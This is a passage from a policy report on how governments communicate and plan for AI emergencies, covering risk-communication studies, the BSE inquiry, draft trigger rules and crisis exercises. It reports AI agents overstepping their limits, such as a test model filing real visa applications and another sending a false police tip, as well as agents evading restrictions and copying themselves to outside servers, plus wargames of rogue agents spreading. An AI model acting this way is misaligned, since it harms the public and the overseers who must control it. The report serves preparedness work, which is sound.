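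The two sets of results are fairly consistent. Extinction may fail as a theme because people have nothing to compare it with. If so, a real case should help, and it apparently did. But listeners then mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and a person who pictures a hostile robot may support regulation but wait for the wrong warning signs. A dial records only approval, but interviews of the kind Morgan and colleagues recommend would reveal what people are picturing.

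People may not need to believe in catastrophe to consent to AI policy. In the first Engagious round, participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The measures included government testing, incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. A campaign about jobs and children might therefore win votes for an AI law, but it would not teach people what to do when an AI agent has shut down a hospital's computers.

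### Admitting uncertainty

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people stop trusting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text containing a figure for British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed, or a statement that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

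On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. Across four pooled experiments, a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and had almost no effect on trust in the source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21.

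The fifth experiment used a real article on the BBC News website. It gave some of the 1,531 readers an unemployment rate of 3.9 per cent with a range of 3.7 to 4.1. They noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians no less than other readers did. Readers who saw the word "estimated" without a range did not notice any uncertainty.

Most of these figures described the present, but a warning is about the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) began with an international survey of 10,519 people about Covid-19 statistics. Giving a range again slightly lowered people's trust in the number but not in its source, and the results for forecasts were similar. Nobody has shown that this holds for an unprecedented AI disaster, where honest experts might give a range of 1 to 40 per cent. Still,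 an official who knows a range should state it, because a general remark about uncertainty damages trust more and tells people less.

### Alarms that come to nothing

A government can fail by alarming people about something that doesn't happen. Tornadoes are the best place to look for the effect of false alarms, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. After allowing for factors such as the strength of the storm, it found that tornadoes killed more people where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent.

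Longer notice of tornadoes prevented about as many deaths as false alarms caused, so forecasters could not reduce deaths just by issuing warnings more or less readily. They have since raised their threshold for warning, and now give fewer false alarms but miss more storms. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons saw merit in the change.

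Other researchers have found that false alarms have a weaker effect, or none, on how people respond to warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, where about 87 per cent of tornado warnings in respondents' counties had been false. A county's false alarm rate did not predict whether people said they had taken shelter or made other preparations. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. Lim and colleagues also review earlier studies with mixed results, including one by Joseph Ripberger and others in which false alarms and missed storms both reduced trust in the weather service.

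Death counts are more reliable evidence than people's memories of what they did, so officials should assume that false alarms do some harm. But areas with many false alarms may differ from other areas in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not measure, and the surveys provide little evidence that a few false alarms will make everyone stop listening.

People could lose patience with AI warnings more easily than with tornado warnings. A tornado warning usually lasts less than an hour and asks people to go to a safer room. An AI warning might last for months, and people might never learn whether the danger was real. Early messages should therefore ask for something easy that is useful even if the danger isn't real, such as keeping a written list of one's medicines.

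### British ministers and BSE

Reassuring the public can fail just as badly. British vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), in 1986. In February 1989, a working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood concluded that the disease was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Later that year, the government banned human food from containing the cattle organs most likely to carry the infection, including the brain and spinal cord.

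In May 1990 a cat died of a disease similar to BSE (mad cow disease), which suggested that BSE might spread to other species. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. In December 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said there was "no conceivable risk" from the beef then on sale. On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told parliament that ten young people had a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that they had probably caught it through exposure to BSE. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain.

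In October 2000, a public inquiry led by the judge Nicholas Phillips found that ministers had not lied, because they believed the risk was remote. It also found that fear of an irrational scare had shaped what they told the public. Ministers and officials had repeatedly cited Southwood's provisional opinion as if it were a scientific certainty. The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and said the public felt betrayed in 1996.

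Repeated assurances that beef was safe damaged trust, and they also gave slaughterhouse workers little reason to be careful when removing spinal cords. The ban on brains and spinal cords protected people only if workers removed them completely, and in 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses. Phillips found that nobody had properly explained the possible danger to the people who had to carry out and enforce the rules.

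Ministers could have said in 1990 that the risk was probably very small but that scientists could not rule it out, which was why the ban existed. Some people would have stopped eating beef, and farmers would have lost money over a danger that was then unproven. The government feared this outcome, but the collapse of the beef market in 1996 was far worse.

An AI minister may be tempted to reassure the public after a break-in, when an investigation has found no evidence of harm. That can mean that investigators have looked everywhere or that they have barely begun, so the minister should say how much they have checked. OpenAI's first email to Australia reported no evidence of access to credentials, and within three weeks that turned out to be wrong.

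### Who should speak

During the BSE crisis, the Ministry of Agriculture was responsible for both promoting British farming and protecting the people who ate its products. The government created the Food Standards Agency in 2000 partly to separate these roles. The government has similarly conflicting roles in AI. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that Britain promised AI regulation but has concentrated on attracting American investment, and the AI Security Institute belongs to the same department that promotes the industry. Fear of blame also makes ministers reluctant to announce a danger they might have prevented.

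Labs know the most about their own systems, but they also sell them, so some critics question their motives for warning the public. An essay in The Wire Science asks why the people who build and profit from AI lead the calls to worry about extinction. It suggests one reason is that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice than dealing with the harm AI does now. Other critics suspect that labs issue warnings to attract investors or burden their competitors.

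Hoes and Gilardi's results weaken the charge that labs talk about extinction to make people forget present harms, because such talk doesn't seem to have that effect. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate should not be "either-or". The suspicion that labs issue warnings to attract investors is harder to answer, because a lab can sincerely believe a warning that also helps it raise money. But some disclosures clearly hurt the lab that makes them, as those about the summer's break-ins did.

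A warning can be true or false whatever the motive behind it. The essay in The Wire Science also says there is no obvious path from today's models to an AI that could defeat every effort to contain it. That claim is somewhat harder to defend now that the agents of 2026 have got around several specific restrictions, though OpenAI could still stop them once it noticed what they were doing.

Conservative listeners in the Engagious groups were unmoved by chief executives' predictions but took a concrete event seriously. This suggests that a lab should report what its system did, with dates and evidence, and leave forecasts to people who do not sell the product. An outside body such as an AI institute should confirm the facts, and people should get instructions from whoever they already listen to in an emergency, such as a hospital or the police. This division of roles also helps where distrust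 is widespread, since players in the games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* found that hostile propaganda succeeded because its audiences already distrusted both government and AI firms.

Scientists are an obvious choice to explain the danger, but they disagree about it in public. They can agree on advice more easily than on probabilities. One scientist may put the chance that an AI agent will disable a hospital system next year at 5 per cent and another at 40, but both can recommend that the hospital keep paper copies of its appointments. A joint statement could give both estimates and then the shared advice, so that people who later hear the two scientists arguing on television already know they disagree.

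### Messages written in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues advise governments to plan how they will describe an AI crisis, so that people understand the response without panic, misinformation or misplaced blame. Officials can write and test most of the text beforehand, leaving blanks for the place, time and affected service.

| Situation | What to say | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A danger exists but nothing has happened | How harm could come about, how likely it is, and one cheap thing to do now | A list of every AI risk |
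| A service has failed and nobody knows why | What has stopped, what to do today, when the next statement will come | Settling on one cause, or ruling one out too early |
| An AI agent is probably responsible | The evidence, who is checking it, and whether the agent is still active | Naming a lab on a guess |
| The agent has stopped | What it reached and what investigators still don't know | "No risk" |
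| The alarm was false | Why officials raised it and what they have changed | Silence |

The second situation is the hardest and perhaps the most likely, because an AI break-in can look like a human attack or an ordinary fault. A hospital service might prepare this message:

> The appointment system stopped working at 6 this morning. We don't yet know why. We are checking for a fault, a criminal attack and an AI system acting without permission. Emergency departments are open. If you have an appointment today, come as planned and bring a list of your medicines. We will not ask you for a password. We will make another statement at noon, even if we have nothing new to report.

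Officials may not want to mention AI as a possible cause, since it would dominate the headlines and the cause may turn out to be a broken server. Leaving it out is better if nobody is seriously considering AI. If investigators are checking for it, leaving it out is riskier, because the news may leak within hours and make the rest of the message look dishonest. Listing AI with the other possible causes is accurate and doesn't commit officials to a theory.

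Later statements will need numbers, which can be given as a range with a best estimate, such as "between 20,000 and 60,000 patients, most likely about 35,000". Van der Bles and colleagues found that this format barely reduced trust in the source. It also leaves room for a correction, whereas an official who announces 35,000 in the morning and 55,000 in the evening will seem to have hidden something.

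Think-aloud tests, in which people say what they are thinking as they read a draft message, matter most for the instruction. "Come as planned" is clear to someone with a routine appointment, but a patient due for surgery may reasonably wonder whether the surgeon can see her records. A few readers would probably raise that question in an afternoon of testing, and the hospital could settle the answer months before anyone needs it.

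## Deciding in advance who acts within a government

A hospital can write its message months ahead, but when a crisis comes, somebody in government has to decide that it is an emergency and who will run the response. An emergency plan settles both questions beforehand.

The plan first names a lead body, the office that calls the others together and settles their disputes. This office should have a duty officer at all hours. The plan then lists the triggers, which are conditions fixed in advance that start the emergency procedure, and the legal power behind each step. A minister can ask a lab to stop a training run, but if the lab refuses, she needs a statute that lets her order it. Lawyers may need weeks to find out whether one exists.

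Officials also need people who can interpret the evidence at short notice. These advisers should already have security clearance and a contract, and should have declared their financial interests, because the person who knows most about a model usually works for the company that made it. The contact list should include cloud providers as well as labs. If an agent has copied itself to rented servers, the lab that trained it may be unable to switch those servers off, but their owner can. Somebody should ring every number on the list each quarter, since people change jobs.

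The plan also needs rules for public statements, covering who speaks, who checks the facts and how soon the first statement comes. It needs conditions for ending an emergency too, which planners can easily forget. Whoever declares the emergency over will take the blame if the danger returns, so officials have a reason to prolong it. The plan could require that, before the emergency ends, the lab has stopped the agent, an outside team has looked for copies for a week without finding any, and the affected services work again. No team can search every server in the world, so somebody has to decide how much searching is enough, and that is easier to settle before a crisis.

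### Cases that a cyber plan misses

Many governments already have a plan for cyberattacks and could add AI to it. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan took roughly this approach, aiming to build AI into the existing doctrine for responding to incidents (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026).

That would have worked reasonably well for the break-in at Hugging Face, but it suits other cases less well. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic was testing a model on filling in a practice copy of an American government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised. In July,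 an Anthropic model also sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company did not detect this until late September. In both cases, a model sent false information through a channel open to the public.

Since 2016 American agencies have divided the response to major cyber incidents. The FBI pursues the attacker, the cybersecurity agency CISA helps the victim repair its systems, and the office of the director of national intelligence pools what the agencies know about the threat. With the visa forms there was no intruder to pursue and little to repair. The useful steps were to warn consular staff, look for more false applications and cut the test environment off from the real website. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations "patch their systems". That advice is standard after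 a break-in but only partly fits a website that worked as intended.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) cites a federal definition of a cybersecurity incident that includes violations of acceptable-use policies, so a lawyer could perhaps argue that it covers the visa forms. The instructions are a bigger obstacle than the definitions, because a plan written for intrusions would still send the wrong people first.

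| Event | Why a cyber plan falls short | Who is needed first |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot helps someone make a pathogen | Nobody has broken into a computer | Police and public-health officials |
| Agents send thousands of false tips or applications | The forms work normally | The offices that receive them, and the lab |
| An agent operates machinery without permission | The harm is physical | The plant's operator and its safety regulator |
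| A model provider fails, and hospitals and banks lose their software | There may be no attacker | The provider and the regulators of those services |

An AI plan therefore needs a first step in which a duty officer works out what kind of harm is spreading and calls the office that deals with it. The plan should also tell victims whom to call and which logs to keep. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga makes this point in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions that four labs disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He objects that the federal practices are written mainly for labs. The objection is sound, although his company sells security services.

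### How Britain planned for the wrong disease

A government's plan may not fit the emergency it faces. In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report, on how well the country had prepared for a pandemic. Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It focused on treating the sick and coping with the deaths, on the assumption that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading. Officials had assessed other new infections separately, and their worst case was hundreds of deaths. When Covid-19 arrived, the government had no plan for testing or tracing contacts on a national scale, and it soon abandoned the 2011 strategy.

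Hallett faulted officials for assuming that a plan for influenza would cover every other scenario, not for preparing for influenza itself, which was a real danger. A government would make the same mistake with AI if it planned only for a repeat of July 2026, in which a single American lab can stop its agents once it notices them. Such a plan would be little help with a model that anyone can download, because no company could switch off every copy. It would also fail if a model helped someone release a pathogen, since most of the emergency would be in hospitals. Planners could avoid this by working through at least one scenario for each of the three sources of harm that Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish.

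The inquiry also found that responsibility was scattered among so many bodies that Hallett called the system labyrinthine. The health department led on pandemics, even though a pandemic also closes schools and borders, and the Cabinet Office coordinated the rest of government. Some preparation stopped in 2018 and 2019 because officials had to get ready for a no-deal Brexit. Planning for an AI emergency would fail in the same ways if several offices had a role in the plan and each expected another to act first, or if the AI emergency team spent a year on some other crisis.

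The third failure was that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not question it enough, while advisers lacked the freedom to voice dissent and fell into groupthink. An AI minister could make the same mistake if her institute reported that a model could not escape its test environment and she asked nothing further. She should ask how many attempts the testers gave the model, whether it might have recognised the test, and which expert disagrees. Hallett recommended that governments bring in outsiders, known as red teams, to challenge their plans and the assumptions behind them. She also wanted an independent statutory body to check the country's preparedness. Anyone could have noticed before 2020 that the strategy covered one disease and was nine years old, although Hallett had the advantage of hindsight and a country with a better plan could still have handled Covid-19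 badly.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The United States began to assign responsibility for AI incidents at the top of government only in autumn 2026. The heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to prevent their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord is voluntary, although President Trump calls it morally binding.

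Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, believes outside audits and reports made directly to company boards have severe implications under securities law. This may well discourage executives from lying about an audit, but it does not help an official who needs to stop a training run immediately.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). Clayton chairs it, and the vice-chairs are Kupor, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members,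 with former AI czar David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

The force adopted its charter on 15 October and divided the work among three committees. Michael leads on reporting and response, Kupor on critical infrastructure and Ferguson on law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael's job includes finding ways for labs to give the government early warnings and regular notifications of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". Clayton is responsible for "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The force also asked the president's science advisers to assess AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

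The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The charter only proposes to examine whether labs should have a legal duty to notify the government. On 12 November, Michael described progress on national reporting standards, and members discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences (CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). The administration had still announced no mandatory reporting after that meeting (IBTimes UK, *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*). Public accounts of the two meetings mention no trigger for declaring an emergency and nobody with the power to order a lab to stop.

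The force has 120 days to report to the president. Its deadline is 12 February 2027 if the period began with the charter, or 1 February if it began with Trump's announcement. CNA's summary of the White House readout suggests that the force itself exists for only 120 days. A permanent plan therefore cannot name it as the lead body, because it may dissolve in February.

Representative Lori Trahan objected that the force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or publicity. Both are Democrats, and their party takes control of both chambers in January, so Congress could try to write the missing powers into law, though Trump could veto the legislation.

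CISA is not on the White House task force, even though it helped write the October practices and would normally assist the victims of a break-in. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without CISA. The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which organises the department's AI cases and is its main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A lab with a serious incident might now reasonably contact NIST, the NSA, Michael's committee, the FBI or California's emergency office.

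Other planners could copy one Justice Department rule. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, prosecutors should tell the department's task force about AI cases when it asks, but they can skip this step if there is an imminent threat to public safety or a risk of losing evidence.

The members of the Super Intelligence Force are unlikely to fall into complete groupthink. Curi describes one camp around Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that has encouraged some oversight, and another, including Sacks and Michael, that worries about slowing the industry. But they disagree about how much to regulate, and both camps could find the same factual error convenient. Clayton says Sacks will lead a study of the risks. Readers will have more reason to trust the study if it includes the views of scientists who disagree with him.

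### China, Australia, Britain and the European Union

China included AI safety in its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks, so officials don't have to argue about whether the emergency system covers AI. Chinese law sorts emergencies into four grades, and higher levels of government take charge as the grade rises. A separate technical framework divides the response to an AI incident into preparation, monitoring and early warning, handling, and review. These stages help a company's staff work in the right order, but a government also needs a rule about who may halt a training run.

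A graded system depends on local officials to report bad news to higher levels of government. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness. An engineer at a Chinese lab who noticed an AI agent misbehaving could face similar pressure to stay quiet, and a national plan would be of little use if local officials didn't pass the warning on.

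Australia set up a taskforce after the Medicare case. The news had taken nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office, so the taskforce could do most good by giving labs one phone number to call and requiring whoever receives a report to pass it on the same day. Since 2021 the government has been able to direct the owner of a critical system to act during a serious cyber incident and, as a last resort, to send in the Australian Signals Directorate. It can use these powers only if the owner is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident, and each authorisation lasts no more than 20 days. But the powers apply to the damaged system, so a minister could not use them to stop an agent running in San Francisco.

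Britain's AI Security Institute cannot order a lab to do anything. In an emergency, one department leads and the Cabinet Office coordinates, an arrangement much like the one Hallett criticised. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption of money, communications or health services. A severe AI incident could qualify, although nobody has tested this. The amendment MPs proposed in March 2026 would have given ministers a more specific power to order a shutdown.

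The European Union comes closest to having a trigger in law. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it. These powers took effect in August 2026. But the EU designed them to supervise a market, and companies have procedural rights that slow enforcement. An order to withdraw a model from sale in Europe would not stop the lab from running it internally in California, where most of the 2026 incidents began.

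### An expert body or a coordinator

A government can give crisis powers to a body of AI experts, or appoint a coordinator and leave those powers with existing agencies. Wilkinson and colleagues lean towards the first option, since they want AI institutes to have a formal mandate to respond to crises. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) goes further. A lab would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate an emergency containment, obtain the information it needs to investigate, and demand stronger security from other AI companies. Its staff would already know how model evaluations work, so nobody would have to explain them during a crisis.

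CNAS (2025) would build more on existing arrangements. Its recommendations include bringing AI companies into an update of CISA's incident playbooks, giving the industry seats in a planned information-sharing centre, and reviewing each incident afterwards. Existing agencies know the hospitals and power companies that may need help. They also have powers they have used before, so a legal challenge during a crisis is less likely to succeed. Kupor has similarly suggested that the Super Intelligence Force may end up dividing AI regulation among federal agencies.

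Somani and colleagues call for comprehensive emergency protocols for cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. Their earlier point about thresholds applies to both designs, because without an agreed threshold the expert body would not know when its powers begin and the coordinator would not know when to call a meeting.

Experts are most useful in the first hours, and other agencies do most of the later work. If a model had helped someone make a pathogen, the AI institute might need a day to find out what the model had revealed, but health officials would be busy for months. Giving the institute wide powers could also make labs less willing to show it unreleased models.

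It is probably best to give the institute one narrow power for the first hours and have a permanent coordinator at the centre of government decide which agency then takes over. The coordinator must be able to decide this even when two ministers want to lead, or when neither does.

### A specimen trigger

The Hugging Face break-in shows where a narrow power could help. For four days after announcing the attack, the company did not know whose agent was responsible. The hypothetical trigger below would require every lab to check whether the agent was its own.

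| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Evidence | An organisation reports that an autonomous AI agent is acting on its systems without permission, or has recently done so. The AI institute's duty officer has spoken to its security staff and finds the report credible. No lab has identified the agent as its own. |
| Decision-maker | The head of the institute. If she doesn't answer within 30 minutes, her deputy decides, and after another 30 minutes the duty officer. |
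| Time limit | Two hours from the report. If nobody has decided by then, the order takes effect. |
| Order | Each lab on the contact list compares its agents' activity with the details of the attack, pauses any agent that matches, and answers "yes", "no" or "not yet known" within 12 hours. Cloud providers on the list preserve the relevant logs. |
| Expiry | 72 hours, or earlier if the operator has come forward and stopped the agent. A minister may extend the order once, for another 72 hours, with written reasons to parliament. |
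| Review | The institute publishes what it ordered, and what the labs found, within 30 days. |

If this rule had applied in the United States and Hugging Face had reported the attack on 16 July, OpenAI would have had to answer by 17 July, about three days before it actually made contact. It might still have answered "not yet known", because a first search of the records can miss things. If a criminal were running the agent on a downloaded model, the trigger would only rule out the labs.

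Some reports will turn out to be false alarms involving human hackers who used AI tools. By the cost and loss rule, the order is still worthwhile at a low probability, since each false alarm would take some hours of staff time at a few labs. For the same reason, the order takes effect if nobody decides. A more drastic step, such as halting all training at a lab, should require stronger evidence from at least two independent sources and should not take effect until a named minister signs.

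The institute should track how often the trigger is met. If orders went out every week, labs would start to treat them as a formality, and the institute would have to raise the standard of evidence.

### Limits on emergency powers

An order to check one's own agents is hard to abuse, but a general power to shut down AI systems is much riskier. A government could use that power to punish a company for criticising it, or to silence a chatbot that people were using to organise protests. Officials who entered a lab during an emergency could copy a valuable model for the intelligence services. A shutdown could also injure people if hospitals depended on the model.

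Governments have misjudged such powers over the internet before. In August 2019 India cut communications in Jammu and Kashmir when it revoked the region's autonomy, citing public order. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish its orders and review them regularly. But high-speed mobile internet did not return to the whole region until February 2021. Courts can correct an emergency order, but the correction may come months after people have lost their business or missed an exam.

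States of emergency also tend to last. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than 45 years. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act has stricter limits. Ministers must show that emergency regulations are urgent and that existing law is not enough. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. They cannot ban strikes. The government did not use the act during Covid-19. It relied mainly on a 1984 public-health law, which let ministers impose restrictions first and ask Parliament to approve them weeks later. A government with two emergency laws may choose the one with weaker safeguards, so the limits on an emergency power over AI should apply whichever statute ministers use.

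Those limits should include a written order that names the systems it covers, an expiry date and a quick appeal to a judge. Officials should be allowed to use what they learn inside a lab only to deal with the emergency, and an independent inspector should check that they delete it afterwards. An agent may still be loose when the order expires, so the law can permit an extension if someone other than the person who issued the order agrees.

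## Rehearsing a crisis

An emergency plan may give the head of an AI institute 30 minutes to answer her phone, but officials have to call her to find out whether she will. They can test such details in a tabletop exercise, where officials or executives talk through an invented crisis. In larger exercises, staff work from their real offices and send real messages, sometimes for days.

### How to build an exercise

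The organisers first choose an objective. "Raise awareness of AI risk" is a poor one because almost any exercise would achieve it. "Find out whether the ministry can get a rogue agent stopped within 12 hours" is better because the players can fail. The scenario should serve the objective. RAND's *Integrating Intermediate Force Capabilities into Wargames* warns that players in military games can lose interest if a scenario merely shows off a technology.

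The players should be the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis, or the deputies who would be on duty at night. A junior adviser can guess what her minister would do, but the minister doesn't learn from the exercise or commit to any of the decisions made in it.

A facilitator releases the scenario in stages. At each stage, players receive only the information they would have at that point in a real crisis, some of it wrong, and must decide what to do before they hear more. Notetakers write down each decision, who made it and how long it took. They also record every question nobody could answer, since someone can often find the answer the following week.

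After the exercise, the organisers write an after-action report, which describes what went wrong and lists corrections. Each correction needs an owner and a date. "Improve communication with labs" will probably never happen, because nobody is responsible for it. A more specific version would be "By 31 March, the institute's head of operations will get an overnight phone number from every lab and ring it", which is easy to check. The organisers should then rerun that part of the exercise to see whether the correction worked.

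### A two-hour AI exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour games for 10 to 16 players, who do not have to prepare. The invented exercise below uses the same length and group size. It tests whether a government can identify who is running an agent and have it stopped within 12 hours. The players include the AI institute's duty officer, a deputy minister, a government lawyer, a press officer, the head of the hospital service, and security staff from a lab and a cloud provider.

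| Minutes | What the players learn | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The objective and the rules. They may use the real emergency plan and their phones. | Nothing yet |
| 10–35 | It is 7pm on a Friday. A hospital group reports that an AI agent seems to be copying patient records. No lab has identified the agent as its own. | Who leads, and whether the report is credible enough to make labs check their agents |
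| 35–60 | It is 11pm. Two labs have answered "no" and a third "not yet known". The agent has reached a second hospital group, and a newspaper has the story. | Whether to disconnect the hospitals before anyone knows the cause, and what to tell the public by midnight |
| 60–85 | It is 6am. The third lab has found its agent and paused it, but a copy may be running on rented servers. Their owner wants a legal order before switching them off. | Who can issue the order, and when the hospitals may reconnect |
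| 85–120 | The scenario is over. | Which corrections to make, who owns each one, and by when |

At 7pm in the scenario, the duty officer should ring the labs' real night numbers. The organisers can tell the labs to expect a test call that month. If nobody answers, the ministry has found a fault that no one can dispute.

The 11pm decision has no right answer, because disconnecting the hospitals protects the records but forces doctors to work from paper. The head of the hospital service may object, and the notetakers should watch whether the players know who can overrule her. The 6am stage tests the players' knowledge of the law. If the lawyer says she would need until Monday to find the right statute, she can start looking the morning after the exercise instead of during a real emergency.

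Before the final discussion, each player should write down privately what caused the worst delay. Otherwise junior staff may agree with the deputy minister. A two-hour exercise leaves out tiredness and shift handovers, so organisers who are worried about those need a longer one.

### RAND's games

RAND has run the largest published series of AI crisis games. It had already used the format, which it calls "The Day After", for nuclear proliferation and, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, for a cyber crisis with officials and telecommunications firms. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine AI scenarios by about October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours.

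*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) was the first published report. In the scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to build artificial general intelligence within a year, and an American company claims to have it already. Girven writes that players in the six runs wanted a credible way to check such claims. A government would need that ability in many AI crises, including ones that do not involve China.

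The Robot Insurgency scenario is closer to the events of July 2026. Players act as the president's senior security advisers. They learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, they hear that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

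Smith and colleagues report that players in all four runs wanted a faster way to identify the attacker, which was almost inevitable because the scenario withheld the attacker's identity. The players wanted to know because they would prepare for a conflict around Taiwan if China had attacked, but seek China's help in locking down networks if the agents were acting alone. They could not do both, so they looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government can plan those steps before it knows anything about the attacker.

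Players in every run also wanted to shut down affected machines but did not know which ones were vulnerable or whether the government could do it. In the two runs where they discussed the public's role, they disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) examine a biological crisis in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. They propose capabilities including better biological surveillance, early-warning systems and ways to monitor proliferation.

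RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China inflames anger over AI and job losses, and its campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign propaganda and sabotage in time to respond. They also worried that state and local officials would have to act first without a clear line of communication with federal agencies.

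These findings depend on who played. Across the four Robot Insurgency runs, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or other organisations, including 11 of the 12 players in one run. In another run, all 11 players were current or former officials. The societal warfare players included law students. Where analysts and officials noticed the same gap, it is probably real. But the players had agreed to spend two hours on an AI crisis, so they may take the danger more seriously than their colleagues do.

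Four runs are also a small sample. If half of all comparable groups would make a given choice, all four would make it by chance one time in 16. More runs reduce this problem but cannot show how likely the crisis is, because the organisers invented it. Games are more useful for finding gaps. One run is enough to discover, for example, that nobody knows how to shut down a set of machines.

### Other exercises with officials and labs

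*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila organised them. In each exercise, 15 to 20 players, all senior officials, acted as members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the government had funded the company that built it.

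Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. Somani and colleagues had pointed to the missing threshold a year earlier, and the exercises suggest that this gap could delay the response to a real crisis. The officials also had to rely on the company's own account of the risk, and acting against it meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. In the second stage, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost most of its leverage.

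Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise on AI scenarios in spring 2025 with the research centre CIGI. According to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, people from government, universities and business took part.

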